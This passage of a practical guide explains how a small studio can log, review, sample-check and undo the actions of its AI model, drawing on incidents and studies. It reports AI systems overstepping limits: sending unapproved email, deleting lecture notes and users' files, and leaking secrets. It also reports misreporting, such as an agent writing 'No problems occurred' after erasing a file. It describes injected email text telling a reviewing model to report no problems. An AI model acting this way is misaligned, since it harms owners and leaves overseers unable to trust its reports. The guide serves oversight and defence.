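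Sometimes the owner knows what happened but not why. In an August 2026 post quoted in The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote that the AI assistant Instinct had sent an "innocuous email" in her name and had not asked her beforehand. She then cut off its access to her email. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it was taking early users' concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026).

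A copy of the message would show Stanton what had gone out in her name, but not why Instinct sent it without asking. Instinct might have had no rule about asking first, lost the rule, or mistaken an earlier remark for permission, and each cause needs a different fix.

Some actions leave even less of a trace. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table* points out that an agent able to finish a booking with a one-time code from Gmail can also read everything else in the inbox. The assistant might then report "table booked", which would be true but leave out that it had opened the mailbox and used a login code. A log that records only actions that change something would miss this too.

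A case involving Muse shows why the record needs the result as well as the request. James Frakes of Los Angeles, who sells vacant land, had his Muse agent answer buyers on Facebook Marketplace. It could send reminders without approval when a conversation went quiet, but it had to flag any offers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, the agent messaged "$1" to a dozen buyers overnight, for properties that typically cost $20,000 to $100,000. A Meta spokeswoman pointed to a similar case, blamed a "display error" that put incorrect characters into outgoing messages, and said Meta had fixed it.

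If the same error affected Frakes, the model may have written a sensible reminder that reached the buyers as "$1". In that case, a log of only the model's text would have looked normal.

### What an entry must hold

The studio's action log needs an entry for each of the 60 daily changes, every attempt that a limit blocked or a person refused, and every use of a login code or password. Each entry has eight parts. The one below records the assistant moving the client's presentation, after the studio has let it change client meetings with approval.

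| Part | Entry for the presentation | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 6 October 2026, 10:47:12, UTC+1 | The harness's clock |
| Trigger | The 10:30 mailbox check, which found the client's email of 10:04 (link to the email and the session) | The harness |
| Instruction relied on | AGENTS.md, version of 1 October: "When a client asks to move a meeting, propose a new date. Offer afternoon slots first." | The harness and the owner's dated copy |
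| Account | The assistant's own account, with permission to edit the project calendar | The connector |
| Exact action | Change the start from Thursday 8 October, 11 am, to Wednesday 14 October, 2 pm, and notify everyone invited | The request the harness passed to the connector |
| Object affected | "Client presentation" on the project calendar, with the event's permanent ID | The calendar service |
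| Approval | The deputy, who leads the project, approved this exact change at 10:46:50 while signed in to a personal account | The approval system |
| Result | The calendar service accepted the change, and a separate check at 10:48 found the event at the new time | The calendar service |

The reply to the client is a separate action, so it has its own entry, linked to this one. If the calendar change succeeds but the email fails, the owner can see that the client still expects to come on Thursday.

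The instruction behind an action is the hardest part to record accurately, because the harness can list the instructions it gave the model but can't observe which of them led to the action. The log should label any explanation from the model as a self-report. The list can still show that a rule was missing, so the harness should also save each summary it makes during compaction. If Summer Yue's harness had saved its summaries, she could have checked whether the model still had her instruction to wait when the deletions began.

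### "Who told it to do this?"

Suppose the third designer finds the presentation scheduled for the wrong day and asks who told the assistant to move it. The assistant's own note might read "Moved the presentation as requested", which leaves out who made the request and whether that person was authorized to make it.

The entry records each person's role separately. The client asked for a new date, but clients can't authorise changes to the studio's calendar. The owner had written the rule under which the assistant proposes dates. The deputy authorised this change by approving it and is the person to ask about it.

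The same parts of an entry help the owner find the cause when something has gone wrong. If an action required approval and the entry shows none, that suggests a fault in the harness or its settings. If the trigger was a stranger's email and the action had nothing to do with the studio's work, the owner should suspect a prompt injection. If the trigger was a scheduled job, the owner can check the schedule and who created it.

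Linking each recorded action to its session helps the owner trace scheduled work. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw's heartbeats run in the assistant's main session, but its scheduled jobs can run in isolated sessions and deliver their results elsewhere. An owner who searches only the main conversation may find no trace of the job that sent a message.

### Records outside the assistant

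The log is more convincing when it agrees with a record that the assistant did not produce. Most owners already have several, and each has gaps:

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sent mail | The recipient, time and final text of a message | The reason for sending it, messages sent through another service, and messages deleted since |
| Account activity page | Sign-ins, devices and connected apps | Usually, what an app did after connecting |
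| Calendar | The appointment as it stands now | Often, the earlier time and the account that changed it |
| File version history | Earlier contents of a file and the account that changed them | Files the assistant only read, and versions the service has discarded |
| Harness log | The model's requests, the approvals and the replies from connectors | Side effects of a command, and anything done outside the harness |
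| Provider's audit log | Events the provider recorded on its own servers | Often, the owner's instruction; some plans don't include the log at all |

When an assistant can use the command line, the record can miss the side effects of its commands, which is a serious gap. The harness may record a command that builds a program but not that a script run during the build altered other files. The model may have no information about those changes either. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Their file system, YoloFS, shows which files each command changed.

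Two records that agree are good evidence only if the same mistake couldn't have produced both. The assistant's daily notes and its end-of-day summary both come from the model, so their agreement adds little evidence. The calendar and the client's copy of the invitation are much better checks on the harness log. The notification sent to invitees can also preserve the old time after the calendar has replaced it.

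When the records disagree, the difference often suggests where to look. If the calendar has changed but the harness log has no matching entry, a person or another app may have made the change, or the assistant may have used a route that the harness doesn't record. If the log has an entry but the calendar doesn't show the change, the request may have failed, or someone may have undone the change.

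These outside records matter most when the owner can't watch the assistant work. Unlike Muse and dots, Instinct doesn't let the owner watch its browser live or take it over, according to Hindustan Times. But a live view is only useful as evidence if someone is watching or the product records it.

### How long the evidence lasts

Services differ in how long they keep old file versions, deleted messages and audit events, and the period often depends on the plan too. The owner should look up the periods for the studio's plan, because a help page written for large organisations may describe a log that a personal or small-team account doesn't include.

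The studio should keep evidence of an action for at least as long as someone might reasonably dispute it. If its projects last four months and clients have two months to question the final bill, it needs the entries about quotations for at least six months. If a source expires sooner, the studio has to copy it into the log.

The owner has to copy evidence at intervals shorter than the shortest time any source keeps it. Intervals of less than half that time leave room for one missed copy. For example, if a service kept old versions for 30 days, copying every two weeks would still save everything after one missed copy, because the oldest uncopied version would be 28 days old.

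The owner should also test the sources. The assistant makes one change of each kind in a test account, and the owner notes where each change appears. The owner looks again just before the stated retention period ends to see whether the evidence is still there. The test takes a few minutes and can reveal, for instance, that the calendar keeps no record of a moved event's original time.

### Keeping the log where the assistant cannot edit it

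OpenClaw's daily logs are the assistant's own notes, so they are not an independent record of its actions. The assistant normally only adds to them, but it can also edit them. Some of the assistants in *Agents of Chaos* had administrator rights on their machines, and an assistant with that much access can rewrite yesterday's log by mistake or because someone has manipulated it.

The harness should therefore write the action log, using a computer account that the assistant can't use. If the assistant has administrator rights, a separate account on the same machine gives little protection, so the harness has to send each entry to another machine or an online account. The harness's credential for sending entries should let it add them but not change or delete them.

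The harness should write each entry in two steps, recording the request before the action and the result afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the owner finds an unfinished entry and knows to check the calendar or mailbox. The harness should also number entries consecutively, so that a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing.

The owner of a hosted assistant usually can't decide how the harness keeps its log. The owner can still build a partial record by having the calendar and file services send change notifications to a mailbox the assistant can't open, and by sending a copy of every outgoing message there. This record won't include the instruction or the approval, but it will show what changed even if the assistant's own history is wrong or disappears.

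Before relying on any of these arrangements, the owner should tell the assistant to delete a harmless test entry from the log. The storage service must refuse the request. If the entry disappears, the owner can't use the log to check the assistant's account of what it did.

### Telling the assistant's actions from the owner's

Outside records are much less useful if the assistant acts through the owner's account. Stanton's assistant used her connected email account, so its message went out in her name. The confusion is worse in a shared office. If the assistant edits drawings as the owner, the version history may credit the owner with every edit, and the other designers can't tell whether a person made the decision.

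Giving the assistant a separate account solves most of this. Its messages are kept in their own sent folder, and its name appears beside its calendar changes and file edits. The three designers must never use that account for their own work, because a single exception would put every later entry in doubt. Some services charge for the extra account, and the studio has one more password to protect.

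Clients may be used to hearing from a particular designer. As long as the assistant only drafts replies, the designer can send them from a personal account, and the log records both the assistant's draft and the version the designer sent. If a reply quotes the wrong price, comparing the two versions shows whether the assistant or the designer introduced the mistake.

If a product lets the assistant act only through the owner's account, the harness log is the main way to tell the assistant's actions from the owner's. The owner should then be slower to let the assistant send anything without approval.

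### The cost to other people's privacy

A complete log of email work can become a second copy of the studio's mailbox. Clients who wrote about a late payment or an illness didn't expect the studio to store their words again in a log of its assistant's actions. The copies may also remain after someone deletes the original emails.

Stored copies can surprise an owner who has disconnected an assistant. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected the assistant Instinct from her Google account and received a summary of her inbox three hours later. Instinct told her it had kept emails for later searches. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* notes that the last stored email reportedly dated from before the disconnection. This supports Instinct's explanation, and the incident does not confirm that the assistant still had access to her account.

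Instinct says in its privacy policy, updated on 17 November, that it stops using and keeping data taken directly from Google Workspace once the user disconnects Workspace, unless the law requires otherwise. Data from other services may remain, including in the chat history, until the user separately asks for it to be deleted, according to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*. An owner who copies client email into a log faces the same problem and has to decide when to delete the copies.

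The studio can store less by recording a link to an incoming email instead of its text. The link stops working if someone deletes the email, so there is good reason to keep the full text where money or an agreement is involved. The studio can keep the final text of the ten replies and quotations that go out each day, since these are its own words and the most likely subject of a dispute. It should remove any passages quoted from the client unless they matter to the decision.

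Login codes and passwords should never appear in the log. An entry such as "used a one-time code from the booking site's email of 10:12" records the action without storing the code.

The owner and deputy need access to the whole log, while the third designer needs only the entries for their own projects. When the six months are up, the studio should delete the entries and their backups unless a dispute is still open.

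## Reviewing the record: how much, how often and by whom

Reading all 300 of the studio's weekly log entries would take five hours at a minute each. A reviewer can save time by checking every action that might do real damage and a random sample of the rest.

### A review calendar

| When | What to check | Who | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | The 19 actions that needed approval, and any attempt that a limit blocked | Someone other than the person who approved the action | 5 |
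| Every week | 30 random entries from the 200 actions that ran without approval, and five incoming client emails | Owner and deputy in turn | 35 |
| Every month | Permissions, scheduled tasks, memory and instruction files | Deputy | 45 |
| After a model update | 60 random entries instead of 30 in the first week, and the test of standing instructions | Owner | 60, plus the test |
| After adding a connector | Every action through it for a week | Owner | About 1 per action |
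| After an incident | Every entry that might have the same cause | Someone not involved | As long as it takes |

The minutes are estimates for this example. The regular checks add up to about 70 minutes a week.

The daily review starts in the assistant's sent folder, because a message without a matching approval is the most urgent problem a reviewer can find. The reviewer then compares each sent message, calendar change and replaced drawing with what the designer approved. The deputy checks what the owner approved, and the owner checks the rest, because people are less likely to notice a mistake in a message they have already approved.

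The reviewer should choose the weekly sample of entries with a spreadsheet's random-number function. Thirty consecutive entries from Tuesday morning would be much weaker evidence, since errors with a single cause tend to occur together. The review includes the five client emails because a log can't show a reply that the assistant never wrote. The reviewer starts from each email and looks for what should have followed.

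Once a month, the deputy lists every connected account and every scheduled task, including each task's creator and when it last ran. The deputy also compares the memory and instruction files with their dated copies. If nobody can explain a permission or task, the studio switches it off until someone can. The deputy does this rather than the owner because the owner granted most of the permissions.

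A model update calls for extra review because earlier clean samples came from a different model and are weaker evidence about the new one. After an incident, the reviewer searches the log for the cause as well as the symptom. If a wrong memory entry led to one bad filing, every action since that entry is suspect.

### Defining an error before looking

Reviewers who decide what counts as an error while they read tend to adjust their standard to the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". The same person and two others noticed that an aquarium's ticket prices varied by day, but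 one wanted the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

The studio can avoid this by writing down its definitions first:

| Action | Error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a project's record | A fact, date or price that the source doesn't support | A designer or client could act on it |
| File or rename a drawing | The wrong project, version or project number | Someone could build from the wrong drawing |
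| Move a meeting | The wrong time, or someone missing from the invitation | A client is affected |
| Send a reply or quotation | Any difference from the text a designer approved | A changed price, date or promise |
| Anything else | An action without a rule or approval behind it | The action reached someone outside the studio |

Matters of taste, such as a clumsy sentence in an internal note, don't count. If the reviewer can't decide, the owner and deputy settle the case together and add it to the definitions, so the next reviewer counts similar cases the same way.

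The last row of the table covers overreach. If the assistant files a drawing correctly in a project it had no permission to touch, it does no harm, but this still counts as an error because the same fault could do damage next time.

### What a sample can find

Suppose a share p of the assistant's actions is wrong. A single random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p, and n checks in a row find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

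1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | Chance that 30 checks include an error | Chance that 60 checks include an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 45% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% | 29 |

If 2% of the 200 unapproved actions are wrong, the assistant makes four errors a week. A weekly sample of 30 will more often than not contain none of them. Reaching 149 checks takes five weeks, and the assistant will have made about 20 errors by then. This delay is acceptable for a misplaced note that a designer can move in seconds.

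The same formula helps interpret a review that finds no errors. After 60 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate about one in twenty sets of 60 checks would find no errors. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of how high the rate could be. After two weeks of clean checks, there could therefore still be as many as ten errors in each week's 200 actions.

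If a reviewer finds one error in 30 checks, the estimated error rate is about 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The reviewer learns more by finding out why the error happened and looking for others like it.

Random sampling works badly for rare actions. The studio sends five quotations a week, and a random sample of 30 from all 300 actions would miss all five in 59% of weeks. It would include a given wrong quotation only 10% of the time. A bigger sample helps little unless it includes nearly everything, and one wrong price can cost more than a year of misfiled drawings. The studio therefore checks every action that reaches a client or overwrites a file, since there are few enough to check them all.

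### How often people miss an error in front of them

The formula assumes that a reviewer recognises every error in the sample. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people recognise errors in a coding agent's work. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

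Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result (39%). Their confidence barely distinguished good reviews from bad ones. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of those who missed defects had run only generic checks, while others had seen evidence of the defect and misread it.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they dealt with the defect, which may be because they stopped to read and think.

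Reviewers of the web-browsing agent had similar problems. In one task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held two. In a second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked "reasonable". They spotted between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen summarised the agent's work.

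The researchers then built a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 more people. Reviewers who spotted a wrong answer did so faster with the new display. But the results suggest that a clearer log can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a group this size. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6.

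These tasks were harder than checking whether a drawing is in the right folder, so the studio's reviewers should catch a larger share of simple errors than the participants did in these tests. But a third to two thirds of the test outputs were wrong, and the participants knew researchers were watching. Someone who checks 30 entries every Friday and rarely finds a fault may well pay less attention.

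Reviewers who miss errors need to check many more items. If a reviewer recognises a share d of the errors in a sample, and the true error rate is p, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. If d is 39%, as in the coding experiment, and the true error rate is 2%, 30 checks have a 21% chance of finding an error, compared with 45% if the reviewer recognised every error. A 95% chance takes about 380 checks instead of 149. If 60 checks produce no reported errors, the true rate could still be about 12%.

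Reviewing one entry carefully for four minutes can therefore be more useful than glancing at four entries. Participants in the last browsing study took just under four minutes per answer. If the studio's entries needed that long, 30 would take about two hours, and it would be better to review fewer than to rush through them all.

### Whether using an assistant weakens its reviewer

Those experiments tested people in a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems makes people worse at overseeing them. The paper builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

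Applied to AI agents, the argument has four steps:

1. A person who delegates a task does it less often and gets less practice at looking for evidence and noticing when something is wrong.
2. That person also follows the work less closely and has less context for judging a particular action.
3. Short of practice and context, and faced with a lot of text, the person relies on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing. This adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.
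4. If a provider trains its model on users' approvals, careless approvals reward outputs that are easy to approve, which makes the next review harder.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The evidence for these steps varies a good deal. Their evidence for the loss of skill is an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies after exposure to AI, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their evidence for the shortcuts comes partly from a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, that interviewed 17 developers. They present the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

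The claim that overseeing agents weakens the overseer is plausible, but it is an inference. The colonoscopy and essay studies concern people who used AI to do a task, which is different from reviewing a log. None of this evidence comes from following people who supervise agents for months and measuring whether they catch fewer errors.

The coding experiment gives some evidence that skill matters. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers dealt with 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones with 39% and beginners with 17%. If an owner's skill faded, their reviews would probably get worse. People with more experience of AI agents did no worse than others, so there was no sign that frequent use had already done harm. But the study had only 36 participants, who reported their own experience, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

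Mitchell and colleagues discuss three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The coding experiment partly supports the view that people will adapt, because participants improved within one session. They saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the gain, and their confidence became no more reliable as a guide.

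Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools, explanations and logs to solve the problem, but they point out that a tired person can misread a good explanation and that explanations can be wrong. In the browsing studies, the clearer display increased confidence much more than accuracy, which supports their point.

The last view is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable, confident answers over correct ones.

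The studio can take these precautions without settling the debate, because they take little effort and most of them would help even if reviewers never lost any skill.

### Habits that keep a reviewer alert

The most useful habit is to judge an action before reading the assistant's explanation. If the assistant moved a meeting, the reviewer reads the client's email, decides what should have happened and only then opens the calendar and the log entry. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the decision first, because people's judgments tend to shift towards an answer they have already seen. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed instead treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Writing down a decision for every entry would be tedious, so the studio could do it for five of the 30.

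Rotating reviewers keeps one person's blind spots from affecting every review. The owner and deputy can alternate weeks. The third designer, who can see only the entries for their own projects, could review those occasionally. Dividing responsibility this way can also mean that nobody notices a pattern, and a shared list of past errors guards against this.

The designers should also do some of the assistant's work themselves. Each could file one batch of drawings and write two client replies from scratch every week. This keeps them familiar with the projects and gives the studio a standard for comparison. If the designers misfile 3% of drawings, for example, an assistant with a 2% error rate is filing more accurately than they are.

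A colleague can measure how well the reviews work by planting known errors. Each week the colleague copies the sample of 30 entries and replaces two entries in the copy with false ones, such as a drawing listed under the wrong project. The real log is unchanged, so the errors can't mislead anyone who uses it. The colleague checks the two original entries separately. If the reviewers catch 12 of the 20 errors planted over ten weeks, their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The studio can then use this rate in the formula instead of the one from the coding experiment.

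Planted errors may also sharpen attention, but the evidence is weak. In the coding experiment, participants dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across the whole experiment, people did no better after a visible failure than before one. If alertness fades that quickly, the planted errors should be placed at random rather than both at the start.

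Reviewers should note when they start and finish. If a sample that used to take half an hour now takes ten minutes, the reviewer may have stopped reading carefully. Salerno and colleagues found that 32% of the software practitioners they surveyed watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, and 42% sometimes skimped on or skipped reading its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information.

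Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements amount to workplace surveillance and that people may start changing how they work to score well on them. The studio should use missed errors to decide whether to shorten, move or reassign the review, and never to rank its three designers.

### When a second model can help

A spreadsheet or a short program can do some checks without a person or a model. It can go through all 300 entries and list every file name without a project number, every recipient the studio has never written to and every outgoing message without an approval. These checks are as reliable on the last entry as on the first, but they find only the problems someone thought to look for.

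A second model can look for less predictable errors, such as a note that contradicts the email it came from. This is already common in software work, where 39% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues used another tool or agent to check the first.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested how well models diagnose an agent's failures in a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, cancellations, emails and stock. They gave 13 models the full records of 62 failed jobs, which averaged 66 steps each. For each job, every model had to choose one step and a replacement action. The researchers then restored the shop to the moment before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent finish the job five times. They subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action, so a model got no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

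The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. Every model failed to repair the same five of the 62 jobs, and the difference between any two models was too small to be reliable. This is a good result for an owner who already knows something went wrong and wants to know where.

Finding an error is a different task from explaining a known one. The researchers told the models in this test that every job had failed, but a weekly reviewer doesn't know which jobs failed, if any. In a second test, five models watched jobs step by step without knowing the outcome, and each could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the weakest of the five at preventing them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, did about as well at prevention as the best model. An owner therefore shouldn't choose a reviewing model by its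 reputation or by how well it explains known failures. Neither test covers the studio's exact case, which is reviewing a finished log that may or may not contain an error.

The studio can run its own test by giving the model the planted errors. Suppose the model flags 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct entries. In a week with 200 unapproved actions, four of them errors, it would flag about 13 entries, including three or four of the errors. A person can check those 13 in a quarter of an hour. A random sample of 30 entries would contain only 0.6 errors on average. If the model caught only 30% of errors, it would flag about 11 entries, of which only about one would be a real error, and the studio would have less reason to use it.

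The second model can also share the first one's weaknesses:

| What they share | What can go wrong | What the studio can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own summary | The reviewer repeats its mistakes | Supply the original entries and emails only |
| A wrong memory or instruction | Both accept a quotation without tax | Supply the client's terms from another source |
| The same underlying model | Both misread a message in the same way | Use a model from a different provider |
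| Hostile text in an email | The text tells the reviewer to report no problems | Give the reviewer no tools and have a person check a random sample |
| No knowledge of conversations in the office | Both approve something that a client cancelled by phone | Have the project's lead check client matters |

Choosing another provider sends client information to one more company, so the studio may have to remove names or leave confidential projects out.

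The random sample should stay even if the second model does well on planted errors. Those errors include only the kinds that someone in the studio has thought of, and the model may miss others. People who read only the entries it flags won't see the errors it misses.

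## Reversing what the assistant did

After a review finds a mistake, the owner has to work out how much of it they can undo. If a studio's assistant misfiles a drawing, a designer can restore the previous state by moving it back. If it sends a client the wrong date, the message is already in the client's mailbox, so the studio can only compensate by sending a correction. If it shares confidential drawings, the studio can contain the disclosure by revoking access, but anyone who has opened the drawings may have kept a copy.

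One mistake can require all three. Suppose the assistant moves a client's drawings into the wrong project folder and emails a link to the folder to another client. The studio ends access to the folder, moves the drawings back and tells both clients what happened.

### What an owner can undo, and for how long

The email time limits below come from Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, *Delete or recover Gmail messages* and *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, and from Microsoft's help page on recalling messages. The limits for files and payments depend on the service, plan or bank, so the owner should look them up and write them down before anything goes wrong.

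| Action | What the owner can restore | For how long | What others will already have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent from Gmail | The message, before it leaves | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, whichever the owner has chosen | Nothing if the owner cancels in time, otherwise all of it |
| Email sent from Outlook.com | The message, before it leaves | Up to 30 seconds, if the owner has turned on the delay | Nothing if the owner cancels in time, otherwise all of it |
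| Email sent to a colleague from an Outlook work account | The copy in the colleague's mailbox | Until the colleague opens it | Perhaps the subject line |
| Email deleted in Gmail | The message | 30 days in the trash | Nothing |
| Email permanently deleted in Google Workspace | Most messages, through an administrator | 25 days after permanent deletion | Nothing |
| Calendar invitation | The earlier time | Until the meeting has passed | The wrong invitation |
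| Changed or deleted file | An earlier version, if the service or a backup kept one | Depends on the service and plan | The wrong version, if anyone opened it |
| Changed sharing setting | The earlier setting | At any time | Everything people opened or copied in the meantime |
| Payment | The money, if the bank or the recipient returns it | Depends on the bank or card issuer | The payment |

Gmail shows an "Undo" option right after an email is sent, and the message cannot be recalled once the chosen delay has passed, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. An owner therefore has to be looking at the screen to undo a wrong reply, and cannot recall one they find the next morning.

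Outlook's recall feature allows more time but applies to fewer messages. The sender and recipient must both have Microsoft 365 work or school accounts in the same organisation, and the recipient must not have opened the message. The studio could therefore recall a message from one of its designers to another, but not a quotation to a client.

Deleted email is much easier to recover, provided the owner notices in time. Choosing "Delete forever" or emptying the trash ends the 30 days early, and the owner of a personal Gmail account then has no way to get the message back. A business account on Google Workspace has the extra 25 days. An administrator picks a range of deletion dates and restores the mail deleted within it, which can include messages the owner meant to delete. The restore can take several days, and the administrator can't stop it once it starts. It does not recover deleted spam,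 labels or drafts, so a studio can't rely on it to bring back drafts its assistant wrote.

Because of the 30-day limit, a monthly check of the trash can miss deleted emails. If the deputy checks on the first of each month, an email deleted just after the 1 October check leaves the trash on 31 October, a day before the next check. Adding the trash to the weekly review takes a minute and leaves at least three weeks for recovery.

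### How often people recovered their files

The best evidence on recovery comes from 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected for February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub, a site where developers report software faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

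Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all of them, and the researchers reviewed its work.

Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is shorthand for that folder on the command line.

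Among cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% (for example, personal files without a backup) and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% were recoverable with substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The remaining 31% were easy to recover, such as files the user could restore with a single Git command.

These percentages don't predict how often an office assistant's mistakes will be permanent. The public reports probably overstate permanent loss, because people are more likely to report a lost drive than a file they quickly restored. Most of the reports concern coding agents, whose users often keep a version history that an ordinary office may lack. But the reports show that recovery often depends on a copy made before the mistake.

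### The professor who lost his lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude told him that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and class notes from 2023, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. Claude had found one wrong page reference in the lecture notes he asked it to update, but had not edited them.

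After Claude deleted a year of Baude's class notes, it asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, an online storage service, or wanted it to try, according to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. He recovered everything through Dropbox's version history.

Baude was luckier than many of the people in the 290 reports. Claude admitted the deletion before he noticed it, and Dropbox had kept the earlier versions. An online storage service that syncs a folder across several devices will copy a deletion to all of them, so an owner needs earlier versions as well as a current copy.

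He could also have given Claude a copy of the old notes and no access to the folder with his syllabus. The same mistake would then have destroyed only the copy.

### How YoloFS makes file changes reversible

YoloFS, the experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built, automates this kind of protection. It sits between the agent and the real files, so it applies to built-in tools and command-line programs alike. It works as follows:

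1. **Staging.** When the agent changes a file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. A journal records every change.
2. **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS marks the current state in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
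3. **Progressive permission.** Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS applies the user's access rules before a file is opened. For files set to "ask", it pauses the command and shows the user the file and the type of access requested. The user can answer once or turn the answer into a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
4. **Final review.** The user sees the overall changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't make this decision or change its own access rules.

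For example, a program the agent is building might contain hidden code that reads the user's login key and alters a settings file. The user can refuse access to the key when the request appears. The altered settings exist only in the staged copy, so the agent or the user can discard them.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that also deleted source files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, as when a publishing script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

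Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. An agent or the person doing the final review might miss one deletion among hundreds of legitimate changes.

On the 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS barely changed how often Claude Code succeeded, but it cut the average number of user responses needed per task from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS and completed every task, so YoloFS isn't the only way to reduce interruptions. But in the 11 damaging tasks, when Codex asked permission to run the command outside its sandbox, it didn't show what the command would do to the files.

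YoloFS runs on Linux and works with coding agents, so a studio that keeps its drawings in online storage can't immediately use it. The studio can imitate staging by giving the assistant a folder of copies and having a designer move accepted files into the real project. This takes time, and colleagues can't see the new files until someone accepts them, so it works best for large batches and replacement drawings.

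### Why email has no full equivalent

YoloFS can delay the effects of a file change because the agent and the user can inspect the result before it reaches the real files. The studio emails a client so that the client will read the message and act on it. The studio can't inspect that result before sending, and it has no control over the client's mailbox afterwards.

A draft is the closest equivalent to staging. A designer can check its recipient, text and attachments but can't see how the client will react. Holding the message as a draft also delays any work that depends on the reply. For example, an assistant arranging a site visit can't confirm the contractor until the client has chosen a date.

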